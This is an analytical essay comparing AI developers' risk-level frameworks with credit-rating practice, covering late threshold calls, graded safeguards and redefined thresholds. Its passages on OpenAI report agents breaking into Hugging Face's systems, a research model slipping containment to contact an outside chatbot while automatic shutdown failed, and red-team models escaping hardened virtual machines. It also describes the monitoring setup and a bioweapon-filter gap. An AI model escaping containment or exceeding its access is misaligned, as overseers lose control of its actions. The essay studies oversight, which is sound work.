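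METR's work made the private estimate public, but it's less clear whether it caused the decision. Three days before METR published, Anthropic wrote that it might "imminently" meet the threshold, though METR had by then finished its work inside the company. Anthropic's public estimates had also been rising. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, cites a speed-up of at least 1.5 times in the system card for Claude Opus 5.5, about six weeks earlier, and about 1.7 times in the card for a Haiku model. These figures may not measure the same thing as the private 1.97, but anyone following them would have thought Anthropic was further from the threshold than its own leading indicator suggested.

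In Anthropic's defense, few outsiders had expected such a large speed-up. The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had predicted a speed-up of 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year, according to Mowshowitz, and METR's team had not expected substantial acceleration.

A change of pace also takes time to show up in test scores. Suppose a developer's models gain 14 points a year and the rate doubles to 28. After three months, the newest model is 3.5 points above the old trend. If test error has a standard deviation of 3 points, chance would produce a gap that large about 12% of the time. After six months the gap is 7 points, which chance would produce 1% of the time. The developer would therefore need about half a year to be sure, even if it knew the old trend exactly. In February 2026, when Anthropic judged that progress had been steady, the faster trend that METR later identified was only about four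 months old.

The delay probably did less harm than raising a rating late usually does, because this threshold is an early warning. METR agreed that the risk from the July models was low, whether or not Anthropic had crossed the threshold.

But an estimate whose range includes the threshold is a poor reason to treat the threshold as uncrossed. The next table lists different best estimates and the probability, given each one, that the pace has doubled. It assumes a 90% chance that the true figure is within a factor of 1.5 of the estimate, which is about as uncertain as METR was in November. The last column shows how much worse raising the level late must be than raising it by mistake to justify raising it.

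| Best estimate of the speed-up | Chance that it is 2 or more | Raise the level if a late raise is worse by at least |
|---|---|---|
| 1.97 times | 48% | 1.1 times |
| 1.7 times | 25% | 3 times |
| 1.5 times | 12% | 7 times |
| 1.3 times | 4% | 24 times |

Anthropic thought its private estimate was probably too high, so the first row overstates the chance it would have given. Even if it had lowered the estimate to 1.5, it should have raised the level unless it thought a late raise was less than seven times as bad as a false raise. For an early warning, it makes little sense to wait until most researchers believe the company has crossed the threshold.

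Anthropic's August estimate therefore seems reasonable, given how hard the pace was to measure. Its decision to wait is harder to defend, and its public description of the estimate left out the information readers most needed.

### What a stated probability would have added in August

Suppose Anthropic had written in August that its best estimate of the speed-up, after allowing for likely errors, was a factor of 1.7, with a 25% chance that it had already reached the threshold. It could also have given the chance of reaching the threshold before the next Risk Report, due within six months. If the speed-up grew by another 20% in that time, the best estimate would rise to about 2.04 and the chance of having reached the threshold to 53%. These numbers are only illustrative, but readers could not estimate either probability from "less than a factor of 2".

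Anthropic could have issued an outlook, as credit-rating agencies do, saying that it expected to reach the threshold within a year. This would have been less precise, because it would not have said how close the company was, but that might suit a company that distrusts its own numbers. It would still have been clearer than reporting lower confidence. SiliconANGLE reported in August that Anthropic did not believe the speed-up was a risk, and few readers would have concluded that from a statement that the company expected to cross its own warning threshold.

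Confidentiality seems a poor reason for leaving the estimate out. Anthropic had the right to redact METR's review in November, and the figure of 1.97 still appeared. In August the company may have been more worried about the number, but competitors would have learned even less about its methods from a rounded probability.

A published probability would also have made the November decision easier to judge. One outcome can't show whether a 25% forecast was right, but after several reports outsiders could check whether events that Anthropic gave a 25% chance happened about a quarter of the time. A 25% forecast would have helped Anthropic too, because reaching the threshold in November would have looked like an outcome it had warned about instead of a correction to its earlier "less than a factor of 2".

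## What happens when a level triggers consequences

A developer doesn't have to act on a published probability, but a change of level can force it to delay a release, build new safeguards or stop training. Credit ratings also have consequences, and these can change the risk that the rating measures. For example, a downgrade that raises a borrower's interest bill leaves it with less money to pay its debts.

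### When two different ratings would both be accurate

Suppose a company owes $1 billion. It pays $70 million a year in interest if its debt is rated investment grade and $80 million if it isn't. Next year's earnings are equally likely to fall anywhere between $68 million and $168 million, and the company defaults if they don't cover the interest. Its chance of default is therefore 2% with an investment-grade rating and 12% with a lower one. If the agency reserves investment grade for companies with a default risk below 3%, either rating will be accurate once the agency has given it.

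Now suppose the whole range of earnings falls by $2 million. Even at the lower interest rate, the chance of default is 4%, which is too high for investment grade. The agency downgrades the company, the interest bill rises, and the chance of default becomes 14%. The fall in earnings alone would have added two percentage points to the risk, but with the downgrade it adds 12.

Gustavo Manso modelled this problem in *Feedback effects of credit ratings* (2013). In his model, the interest a company pays depends on its rating, so the rating affects its chance of survival. Even an agency that aims only for accuracy may respond to a small shock with a downgrade of several notches, and the company may default immediately. Manso concludes that agencies should consider how a rating affects the borrower's survival as well as whether it is accurate. In the example above, either rating would be accurate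 before earnings fall, so the agency should choose investment grade, which keeps the risk at 2%. After the fall, the agency could keep that rating only by publishing something it knows to be wrong.

The risk jumps in the example because the interest rate changes abruptly at one boundary, which is called a cliff effect. Real bond markets have had a similar cliff. *The Procyclical Role of Rating Agencies* (Ferri, Liu and Stiglitz, 1999) cites Moody's figures from 1994 in which yields rose across the investment grades from 8% at Aaa to 9% at Baa3. They rose another percentage point over the next two notches, down to Ba2.

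This cliff became steeper in the East Asian crisis. Ferri and colleagues measured how much more interest 15 emerging economies paid than the US government did. The two notches below Baa3 accounted for about 19% of the total difference in that extra interest between Aaa and B3 ratings in early 1997, and about 40% that November and December. These are rough estimates from only 15 countries, but they suggest that losing investment grade hurt most when agencies were most likely to remove it.

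### The East Asian downgrades

Moody's had rated South Korea A1 since 1990. It lowered the rating to A3 in November 1997 and to Ba1 in December, a fall of six notches in about two months. Thailand's rating fell five notches in 1997, and Indonesia's fell six between December 1997 and March 1998. S&P did not downgrade Thailand until September 1997, well into the crisis. No country had lost an investment-grade rating in the Mexican crisis three years earlier, but five did between 1996 and 1998.

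Ferri and colleagues compared the downgrades with changes in the countries' economic fundamentals and concluded that the downgrades were excessive. They argue that this made foreign borrowing more expensive, cut off capital and worsened the crisis for at least some time. They suggest that the agencies were trying to repair their reputations, since an agency that has just missed a crisis can look more careful by being severe. AI developers could make the same mistake if criticism for raising one risk rating too late led them to overreact to the next model.

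Other researchers doubt that the downgrades did much harm. According to Kaminsky and Schmukler, a 2001 paper by Mora agreed that ratings were procyclical, tightening in bad times and loosening in good ones, but questioned whether the downgrades had raised borrowing costs or reduced lending. *The Role of Rating Agencies in Financial Crises* points out that most of the downgrades came shortly before the crisis ended, and some came after countries had begun to recover. This timing is hard to reconcile with the claim that the downgrades accelerated the crisis.

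In *Do Credit Rating Agencies Add to the Dynamics of Emerging Market Crises*, Kraeussl (2003) found that credit rating agencies substantially influenced the size and volatility of lending to emerging markets, especially when they downgraded a government.

This dispute is hard to settle because agencies and lenders respond to the same bad news, so lending may fall after a downgrade that didn't cause the fall. But the case against the agencies doesn't depend entirely on the answer, because a downgrade that arrives as a crisis is ending is of little use as a warning, even if it does no further damage.

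### Ratings that are steady on average but overreact when they change

Stable ratings should dampen procyclical swings, since lenders have less reason to panic if an agency doesn't downgrade companies just because of a recession. In *Are credit ratings procyclical?*, Amato and Furfine (2003) tested whether S&P rated US companies this way between 1981 and 2001. Their statistical model predicted each company's letter grade from its size, the riskiness of its shares, and financial ratios such as earnings relative to interest payments. They then checked whether adding the state of the economy improved the predictions.

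Across all companies and years, Amato and Furfine found very little sign that S&P's ratings were too sensitive to the economy. But many of these ratings could have been out of date, because S&P may not have looked closely at every company every year. So Amato and Furfine repeated the test using only ratings that S&P had just issued or changed. These ratings were too sensitive to the economy. Companies with similar finances got better ratings in booms and worse ones in downturns.

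Some of the apparent overreaction in the second test may reflect real information, because when S&P changes a rating in a recession, the reason is more likely to be bad news that the company's accounts don't yet show. Still, the comparison shows how an agency can look steady on average because it leaves most ratings alone, while overreacting to the economy whenever it changes one.

A sticky rating can also lead to a sudden, large downgrade. The agency ignores small changes while the gap between the rating and the borrower's real condition grows, then closes the gap when the economy is at its worst. Kiff and colleagues found the same weakness in through-the-cycle ratings. An AI developer shouldn't treat a level that has stayed unchanged for two years as evidence of good judgement. It would learn more from checking whether its past changes were too large or too late.

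### Reducing the consequences of a downgrade

After the 2008 financial crisis, regulators tried to make credit ratings matter less. The Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulation among major economies, published its *Principles for Reducing Reliance on CRA Ratings* in October 2010. The board asked authorities to remove or replace references to ratings in laws and regulations wherever they could find a suitable alternative. It also wanted banks and large investors to make their own assessments of credit risk. They could still use ratings as information, but a downgrade should no longer force them all to sell at once.

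Replacing ratings with something more volatile could make the problem worse. Lecomte and Torres report that ratings are procyclical, but less so than other measures of credit risk, such as the price of insurance against default. If a rule forced funds to sell whenever that price passed a limit, they would sell earlier than under a rating rule, but also more often.

Lecomte and Torres also studied the six largest French banks during the wave of downgrades in 2020. The downgrades did not significantly increase the average risk that regulators assigned to the banks' assets, because the banks relied mostly on their own internal ratings. Regulators require banks to hold more capital against riskier loans, so a significant increase could have forced the banks to raise capital or lend less during a recession.

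That protected the banks from outside downgrades, but it also gave the job of rating to the companies that a bad rating would hurt. AI developers are already in this position. For them, the more useful part of the remedy is to reduce the consequences of any single change of level.

### What OpenAI's pauses cost in 2026

Raising an AI model's level can delay the developer's work, which reduces revenue and may let competitors get ahead.

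Under OpenAI's framework, work on a High model can continue, but if a model reaches Critical, OpenAI has to "halt further development" until it has specified safeguards that meet a Critical standard. In April 2025, OpenAI expected to update the framework before any of its models reached Critical. In August 2026, when OpenAI already thought Astra might be Critical, Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that the company was still rewriting the framework.

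After its agents broke into Hugging Face's systems, OpenAI responded in stages instead of stopping everything. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes the first steps. The company immediately stopped running its frontier models in research clusters on any work that could execute code or use tools with internet access. It soon restored a more limited way to run code, then decided separately for each kind of work whether it could safely resume.

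OpenAI also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release. In this kind of training, a model attempts tasks and gets rewards for good results. According to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026), this was the first time OpenAI had paused any development over safety concerns.

Some work stopped for longer. On August 18 many Astra jobs were still waiting to move to more secure systems, with safety and alignment research first in the queue. OpenAI restarted a large reinforcement learning run on August 28 and was still holding back some smaller experiments on September 1.

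OpenAI said that securing its research systems had brought "great cost and delays" but gave no figures for either. It estimated that monitoring uses roughly 20% as much computing power as running the monitored models. Simple detectors check a model's internal activity at every step and pass anything suspicious to AI investigators, which need more computing power. If the investigators find a likely breach of an important security boundary, they alert staff, who are expected to pause the work unless they can establish within 30 minutes that it was a false alarm.

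If a developer has a fixed amount of computing power, a 20% overhead leaves about 83% of it (1/1.2) for the work. Over a year, the developer loses the equivalent of two months of the monitored work, about four times as much as in a two-week pause. The comparison leaves out some losses from a pause, such as idle staff and missed launch dates, but it suggests that a permanent safeguard can set a developer back more than a temporary stop, even though it attracts much less attention.

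OpenAI paused again in September, this time because of an incident rather than a risk level. A research model found a gap in the controls meant to keep it offline and contacted an outside chatbot for help with a question. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) reports that monitoring raised an alert within 15 minutes and a person acknowledged it three minutes later. The automatic shutdown then failed, and the model ran for another two and a half hours before someone stopped it by hand.

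The second pause covered training, testing and any use of OpenAI's most capable models with tools. It lasted until October 1, according to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*. OpenAI also decided not to resume training the model involved and to start a new run with more work on alignment, so it lost more than the 11 days of the pause.

### How these costs affect the decision to raise a level

When a higher level brings a halt, the people who assign the level know how much the halt will harm their company. They can avoid some of that harm by waiting to assign the level until the required safeguards are ready. OpenAI restarted its large training run four days before it rated Astra Critical, so the formal rating never stopped the run. By then, the provisional designation had led to tighter controls.

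Making the consequences milder removes only part of the pressure. Under Anthropic's policy, a model that crosses the threshold for AI research counts as "highly capable", but development doesn't automatically halt. Instead, a Risk Report that covers the model must have a full external review if the public version leaves out important information. That is a much smaller burden than stopping development, yet Anthropic still waited until November to say that it had met the threshold. One case can't show how much the consequences mattered, especially as the pace of research was so hard to measure.

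Competition adds to the pressure, because a company that pauses alone loses ground to its competitors. *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (Axios, 2026) reported that when OpenAI announced its August pause, Anthropic said its own guardrails prevented the kind of behaviour that might require one. The article also noted that neither company was stopping. If competitors slowed down together, none would lose its position, but they could face legal trouble. TechSpot reported in September that Anthropic's chief executive had called for slower development, with support from OpenAI's chief executive, and that this call had helped to trigger an antitrust lawsuit.

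### Clauses that depend on competitors

Both companies' policies take competitors' actions into account. OpenAI may reduce the safeguards it requires in a field if it can rigorously confirm that another developer has released a High or Critical system without comparable protection. To do so, it must publicly acknowledge the change and judge that the change doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also keep its own safeguards stronger than the other developer's and share information to support this.

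The reasoning is that one company's safeguards prevent less harm if attackers can get the same help elsewhere. But the least careful developer could then set the standard for everyone. If that developer's safeguards are very weak, OpenAI could weaken its own far below their current level and still be more protective. The condition about overall risk is therefore the more important limit, but OpenAI itself judges whether it is met.

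Anthropic makes a similar argument about pausing. If it stopped while less careful developers continued, they would set the pace, and Anthropic would lose the ability to do safety research on the most advanced models. It therefore commits itself to delaying development only in certain circumstances, although it says it may pause in others:

- If Anthropic has or will soon have a highly capable model, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it will delay as needed until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. This commitment ends if it no longer believes it has a significant lead.
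- If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that argument, it will delay as needed until its own protection is at least as good.

A third commitment applies when a competitor adopts a significantly better safeguard that Anthropic could match at similar cost. Anthropic will then make a significant effort to catch up, but won't necessarily delay development.

The second commitment is easy to escape, because one careless competitor is enough to cancel it. If four competitors each independently have an 80% chance of meeting the standard, the chance that all four do is only 41% (0.8^4). Anthropic would also need strong evidence about each of them. The problem with the first commitment is that it applies only when Anthropic is clearly ahead, which is when a delay would hurt it least.

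Anthropic also has rules for using competitors' risks to justify its own. If Anthropic decides that the risk from AI across the industry is high, and goes ahead partly because its own models add little to that risk, its Risk Report must compare its models and safeguards with those of competitors. If this argument plays a major role in the decision, Anthropic's board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust must also explicitly approve the report.

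Neither company's clause changes the level. A model that OpenAI rates High stays High if a competitor behaves badly, and OpenAI has to admit that it is requiring less protection. This is much better than letting competition affect the rating, because readers can still see how dangerous the model is and judge the company's excuse separately.

### Graded safeguards instead of one switch

A developer can avoid a cliff by introducing safeguards one at a time as the evidence of danger grows. The next table gives invented costs and benefits for three safeguards, all in the same units. Each safeguard is worth using when its cost is less than the probability that the model is dangerous multiplied by the harm the safeguard would prevent if it is.

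| Safeguard | Cost | Harm prevented if the model is dangerous | Worth using above a probability of |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closer monitoring | 1 | 40 | 2.5% |
| Restricted access | 3 | 30 | 10% |
| Halting development | 12 | 30 | 40% |
| All three together | 16 | 100 | 16% |

A developer that can only turn all three safeguards on or off together should leave them off until the probability reaches 16%, even though monitoring is worthwhile at much lower probabilities. At 20%, the developer halts development, although halting on its own isn't worthwhile below 40%.

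Graded safeguards can also reduce how often a developer reverses course. Suppose six successive assessments put the probability of danger at 8%, 20%, 12%, 18%, 30% and 14%. If a single threshold triggered every safeguard, the developer would turn them all on after the second assessment, off after the third, on after the fourth and off after the sixth, stopping and restarting development twice. With graded safeguards, it would monitor the model throughout, restrict access from the second assessment onward and never halt development.

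If the estimates instead alternated between 8% and 12%, the single switch would work better. It would stay off, while the graded system, which has more boundaries to cross, would add or remove access restrictions every time. The developer can avoid most of these changes with hysteresis, for example by lifting the restrictions only when the probability falls below 5%. Keeping restrictions on unnecessarily is far less disruptive than keeping development halted.

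Grading works best if the developer builds the safeguards before it needs them. Much of OpenAI's work stopped in August because the more secure systems weren't ready. If such systems take ten weeks to build, a developer that starts only when a model reaches the threshold must either stop for ten weeks or work without them. A developer that starts ten weeks earlier avoids both. That model might turn out not to need the safeguards, but when capability is rising, a later model probably will.

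Developers can also limit how much work a stop halts. OpenAI's *Control Room* describes a system that can halt the output of a single research job within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. Models also stop if the system goes down. When a stop affects one job instead of a whole research programme, a false alarm does little damage, so staff can act on much weaker evidence.

Some safeguards don't need to depend on a level. In September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed requiring developers to document their safety measures before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. This resembles the Financial Stability Board's approach, because whether anyone examined the risk would no longer depend on the rating being correct.

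If a company's risk levels take safeguards into account, as Anthropic's do, the company should also decide which safeguards to keep by asking what the model could do without them. Suppose it tightens its safeguards because the risk is high, and the remaining risk then falls to low. If it removes them because the level is now low, the risk will rise again and the cycle will repeat.

### Where graded safeguards fail

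Outsiders can check a complete halt more easily than a graded response. OpenAI's staged restart was probably more sensible than stopping all work on Astra, since some of that work was safety research. But OpenAI had promised a halt in its framework, and outsiders can't easily tell whether holding back some training while continuing the rest kept that promise. A graded policy gives a company more room to do less than it should. Publishing the steps in advance, with the evidence that would trigger each one, would limit that room.

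Several layers of protection can also share a weakness. If three safeguards each fail 10% of the time for unrelated reasons, all three fail together only 0.1% of the time. If one flaw disables all three 5% of the time, they fail together at least 5% of the time, and adding more safeguards with the same flaw won't bring that rate below 5%. After the September incident, OpenAI used its strongest models to attack its new containment. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* describes how the models escaped from hardened virtual machines, found new routes to the internet and communicated between tasks that should have been isolated. A developer needs to find such flaws before it relies on a safeguard instead of a halt.

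Graded safeguards protect least when a step can't be reversed, such as publishing a model's weights. Offering the model as a hosted service first gives the company time to learn more, but publication itself can't be done in stages. Theft of the weights is just as hard to undo, so security has to be in place before the model is worth stealing.

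## Correcting a rating, lowering it and redefining the scale

A developer that relies on safeguards instead of halting may later discover that one of them wasn't working. Anthropic disclosed such a failure in August 2026 and corrected a risk level it had published in February. Outsiders may see only one changed word whether a developer corrects, lowers or redefines a level. A correction means the old level was wrong when it was published. Lowering a level means the danger is smaller than it was, or than the developer had reason to fear. Redefining a level changes what it means, so a model can become more dangerous without receiving a higher level.

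### Eleven months without filters

Anthropic's ASL-3 protections depend heavily on classifiers that block requests for help with biological weapons. Anthropic's plan for these protections exempted some users. From May 2025, when the protections began, until April 2026, a flag meant only for internal use also switched the classifiers off on the platforms where contractors rate and test models. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that about 50,000 people had this access and generated around 133 million exchanges. Outside vendors had vetted these people, but many vendors' checks could not have stopped even the less skilled attackers Anthropic worries about. The flag also switched off logging, so the usual reviews did not cover this traffic.

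Anthropic did not consider these platforms as a source of risk in its February report, and it rated the risk from chemical and biological weapons "very low". It now says the February rating should have been "low". The models were the same, but Anthropic rates the risk that remains with safeguards in place, and it had since learned more about those safeguards.

A small gap can matter a lot when the filters are otherwise good. Suppose classifiers stop 99% of the dangerous requests they check, but 1% of dangerous requests arrive by a route without classifiers. Out of 10,000 dangerous requests, 99 get past the classifiers and another 100 are never checked, so the gap roughly doubles the number that get through. If the classifiers stop 99.9% of what they check, the same gap multiplies that number by about 11.

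Anthropic had Claude Sonnet 5 check everything people had typed during the period, and it flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams and 378 from red-teaming, in which people try to get forbidden answers. Staff read the remaining 62, plus 30 red-teaming transcripts chosen at random. They found a handful of conversations with possible harmful uses but no clearly concerning misuse.

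The red-teaming transcripts are the weak point in this review. Anthropic admits that an attacker could probably have got a red-teaming job at one of its vendors, where dangerous questions would have looked like ordinary work. If the 30 transcripts came from the 378 that Sonnet flagged, about 34 of the 378 (9%) could still be concerning even though none of the 30 were. Anthropic had just searched 133 million exchanges, so reading the other 348 transcripts would have been little extra work.

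Anthropic thinks the gap is very unlikely to have raised real-world risk, partly because most of the conversations were short. Mowshowitz doubts that short conversations are so safe, since an attacker may be stuck on a single step that one good answer could solve. Both worry more that a gap this big makes other undiscovered gaps more likely. There was already a second gap on the same platforms, where a few contractors had obtained a key that gave them unauthorised access to several models, including Claude Mythos Preview without biological classifiers for about two weeks.

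### Why a correction is not a reversal

A reversal replaces the current level with another, whereas a correction changes the level for a past date. The two Risk Reports as published show chemical and biological risk rising from "very low" in February to "low" in August, but the corrected record shows "low" both times. This difference affects estimates of how fast risk is growing, so a developer should keep both versions visible.

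The same report also included an ordinary increase. According to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising* (2026), Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk from misalignment in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low", citing recent cybersecurity incidents. The Next Web adds that Anthropic thought its arguments "likely still support" the lower rating but made the change because it had become less certain. If the incidents showed that Anthropic had been too confident about how its models behave, it was probably too confident in February as well, so part of this increase may be an unlabeled correction.

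The rules that prevent reversals have little use here, because the finding that a filter was off for eleven months isn't a noisy measurement. Anthropic's readers still had to wait at least three months for the corrected rating, which appeared on August 14 although the gap had closed in April. Anthropic's policy doesn't require an off-cycle update when a safeguard fails, and mostly leaves such changes to the next regular report. OpenAI's framework is better on this point because it counts a serious incident as a possible reason for an update.

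Anthropic published this correction after looking for mistakes in its own work. Corrections are embarrassing to publish, and judging this one as harshly as a whipsaw would discourage other developers from looking for their own mistakes.

### What would justify lowering a level

A capability level describes what a model can do, so if the model hasn't changed, only better evidence can justify lowering its level. One reassuring result is often not enough. Suppose a developer thinks there is a 30% chance that a model can help a novice make a weapon. It runs a study that would detect this ability 80% of the time if it exists and give a false alarm 10% of the time if it doesn't. If the study finds nothing, the chance that the model has the ability falls to 9%. That is still above the 5% at which the developer should act if raising the level too late is 20 times as bad as raising it unnecessarily.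 A second, independent study with the same result would lower the chance to 2%. A single study that detected the ability 95% of the time would lower it almost as much.

A developer that hopes to clear a model should spend its money on a study that a dangerous model would be unlikely to pass. With hysteresis, the probability that the model is dangerous would also have to fall well below 5% before its rating was lowered.

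A level that measures remaining risk can also fall if safeguards improve or if society becomes harder to attack, for example because software companies have fixed the flaws that a model can find. But the classifier gap, in which Anthropic's filters worked but weren't on for 50,000 people, shows how carefully a developer has to check that its safeguards have improved.

Anthropic released Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, in October 2025 with ASL-2 protections, although the larger Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.1 had ASL-3. The launch announcement, *Introducing Claude Haiku 4.5* (2025), explained that testing had shown only limited risks from weapons production. This was not a lowered rating, because Haiku 4.5 had never held the higher level. Anthropic judged a new and weaker model on its own results, as it had with Sonnet 4.

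The Chinese developer Moonshot tried to remove a dangerous ability from Kimi K3.1 Pro, a model otherwise near the frontier, by taking material about cyberattacks out of its training data. The Next Web's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026) reports that the model's score on a hacking test fell from 90.5% to 81%. The previous model had scored 33%, so Kimi K3.1 Pro kept about five-sixths of the gain over its predecessor. On this test, the removal would justify a lower level only if the threshold lay between 81% and 90.5%.

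Moonshot also published the model's weights in November, so other people can try to train the missing skill back in. If a developer removes an ability from a model and wants a lower risk level for it, the developer should first make a serious attempt to restore that ability, then rate the model on the result.

No developer lowered an existing model's level in either case, and Anthropic's public log of its policy, which runs from 2023 to May 2026, lists no such reduction. The Next Web reports that Anthropic did loosen the biology safeguards on one of its public models in 2026. That changes how the company responds to a danger, and it can have good reasons to do so without finding that the danger has shrunk.

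### How Anthropic's definitions moved

A developer can also avoid raising a level by changing that level's definition. Anthropic gives its reasons for revising its policy since 2023 in the policy's change log. The table lists the revisions that most affect the comparison of old and new ratings.

| Date | What changed | Anthropic's reason |
|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | A model able to copy itself and survive independently triggers more testing, instead of ASL-3 protections | At the levels first considered, this ability doesn't call for ASL-3 |
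| March 2025 | New threshold for helping state weapons programmes; AI research threshold split in two | To make clear which abilities need more than ASL-3 |
| May 2025 | ASL-3 security no longer has to stop sophisticated insiders | Theft by employees adds little to the risks ASL-3 addresses |
| February 2026 | Anthropic's own plans separated from its recommendations for the whole industry | One company can't keep total risk low by itself |
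| May 2026 | New wording for novel chemical and biological weapons | To follow the threat of concern more closely |
| July 2026 | A steady overall pace doesn't meet the AI research threshold, even if progress would be much slower without AI | The threshold is meant to catch AI progress that feeds on itself |

The March 2025 revision added a threshold, but the October 2024 and May 2025 revisions made the policy less demanding.

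In May 2025, Anthropic argued for excluding insiders because it thought the main danger from ordinary chemical and biological weapons came from many people using a model without its safeguards. It considered this more likely to happen through a universal jailbreak, a technique that defeats the safeguards on most questions, than through theft. Few employees could steal a model anyway, though the exact number was unclear. Readers of the policy estimated that there were anywhere from 50 to 3,000 sophisticated insiders.

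The argument is reasonable for the two routes Anthropic compared, jailbreaks and stolen weights, but Anthropic missed a third route to the outcome it feared. The classifier gap began that same month, and was already open or about to open when Anthropic made the comparison. It gave tens of thousands of people a model without its filters.

The February 2026 rewrite changed what happens when a model reaches a threshold. The May 2025 version described the policy as a commitment by Anthropic "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" unless its safeguards kept the risk acceptable. For each threshold, the new version lists Anthropic's own plans and, separately, what the company thinks every developer should do. For novel weapons, Anthropic plans to extend protections at least as strong as ASL-3 to more uses. Its recommendation for the industry would probably require security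 close to the fourth of five levels on a scale from the research organisation RAND. That level is meant to stop most attacks by the most capable states.

In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Mowshowitz accepted that Anthropic's list of what it will do alone could legitimately differ from its list of recommendations for the industry. He also welcomed the advice that the industry should guard against insiders, including the chief executive. Nine months earlier, Anthropic had removed sophisticated insiders from the threats covered by its own security standard. By separating the lists, Anthropic is honest about what it will do alone, but crossing a threshold now commits it to less as a result.

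### OpenAI's missing levels

OpenAI dropped its "low" and "medium" levels in April 2025 as unused, although the first version of its framework, from 2023, had allowed it to release a model only if the risk with safeguards in place was medium or lower. Under the new version, OpenAI instead judges whether the safeguards for a High model are good enough. The two rules may often lead to the same decision, but the old one required OpenAI to publish a rating of the remaining risk.

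In the same revision, OpenAI stopped rating persuasion, the ability to change people's beliefs or actions. It had rated GPT-4o and o1 as medium risk for persuasion. OpenAI said it would handle persuasion through its rules for model behaviour, a ban on using its products for political campaigning and lobbying, and investigations of misuse. Its framework now covers only harms that are immediate or impossible to remedy, and propaganda often works slowly enough for a company to notice and respond.

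Fortune reported that Oren Etzioni, a former head of the Allen Institute for AI, thought the change was a mistake because models were becoming more persuasive. OpenAI's reply would have to address monitoring, because investigations can catch an organised campaign but may miss a model that persuades its users one at a time. GPT-4o and o1 had medium ratings for persuasion. Newer models have no such rating, which does not mean that they are less persuasive.

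### Did the borrowers change, or the standard?

Economists have studied a similar problem in credit ratings for more than 25 years. In the 1980s and early 1990s, agencies downgraded American companies more often than they upgraded them, either because the companies had become weaker or because the agencies had become stricter.

*The Declining Credit Quality of U.S. Corporate Debt* (Blume, Lim and MacKinlay, 1998) separated these explanations with a statistical model of investment-grade ratings from 1978 to 1995. The model gives each company a score based on facts such as its debts and its earnings relative to interest payments, then adds an amount that depends only on the year. The rating depends on which band the total falls into. The yearly amount should have stayed roughly level if standards had not changed, but it fell. A company with the same accounts would therefore have received a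 lower rating in 1995 than in 1978, so stricter standards explained at least part of the downgrades.

Later work showed that this test can mislead. Jorion, Shi and Zhang (2009), in *Tightening credit standards*, found no tightening among companies below investment grade. They attributed most of the apparent tightening among investment-grade companies to a decline in the quality of accounts. If reported profits have become less reliable, an agency that gives a lower rating for the same reported profits may be applying the same standard as before.

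Alp (2013), in *Structural Shifts in Credit Rating Standards*, found that from 1985 to 2002 standards became stricter for investment-grade companies and looser for speculative-grade ones, then became stricter for both. Baghai, Servaes and Tamayo (2014), in *Have Rating Agencies Become More Conservative?*, estimated that a company with the same characteristics would have been rated three notches lower in 2009 than in 1985. Defaults had fallen over the period, so the extra strictness was not fully justified. Lenders seem to have partly allowed for it, because they charged the companies most affected less interest than others with the same rating.

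AI developers can run a more direct version of this test because an old model, unlike a company, can be kept exactly as it was. Whenever a developer changes a definition, it can rate its old models by the new wording and its new models by the old wording. If a new model would have crossed the old threshold but doesn't cross the new one, the change in definition kept its level down. METR did something similar when it enlarged its set of tasks and remeasured 14 models. The comparison requires test scores to mean the same thing in both periods, so a leaked or saturated test can spoil it, just as unreliable accounts did.

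### Anthropic's weapons threshold by the old wording

Anthropic's threshold for novel weapons is a good case for this test. In February, Anthropic defined it as the ability to "significantly help" threat actors, such as moderately resourced teams with expert support, to make weapons that could do damage "far beyond" that of COVID-19. Since May, a model has had to "functionally substitute" for scarce experts, meaning that a well-funded team could use it in place of one of perhaps a few hundred world-leading specialists. The new wording requires much more from the model, but it also covers less extreme weapons, those with consequences comparable to COVID-19's or worse.

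According to The Next Web, the August report concludes that Anthropic's models may give significant uplift to relevant threat actors but don't meet the new threshold. "Significant uplift" is very close to "significantly help", so the models might have met that half of February's definition. Whether they would have met the other half depends on how destructive the resulting weapons could be. Anthropic could settle this by saying whether it thinks the July models meet February's definition.

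Mowshowitz thinks that a model replacing scarce experts is a reasonable main scenario but worries that Anthropic will now consider only that scenario. A model might, for instance, make a team of ordinary scientists much faster without replacing any one specialist. He expects developers to rewrite a threshold when a model crosses it in a way they consider harmless, and to act with caution when a model is obviously risky but hasn't technically crossed it. He would rather they honoured the original threshold, even if that has some drawbacks, because it was set in advance to stop a company from talking itself out of it.

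He also accepts that developers must sometimes be able to relax a rule, since otherwise they would never dare to write a strict one. The timing of a change therefore helps in judging how suspicious to be of it. Anthropic has to publish a new version of its policy no later than the day it takes effect, so it can change the policy without advance notice. A developer could instead rate the next model under both the old and new wordings and apply the safeguards required under the old one. This would have required more of Anthropic in May 2025, when it narrowed its security standard eight days before it first had to meet it.
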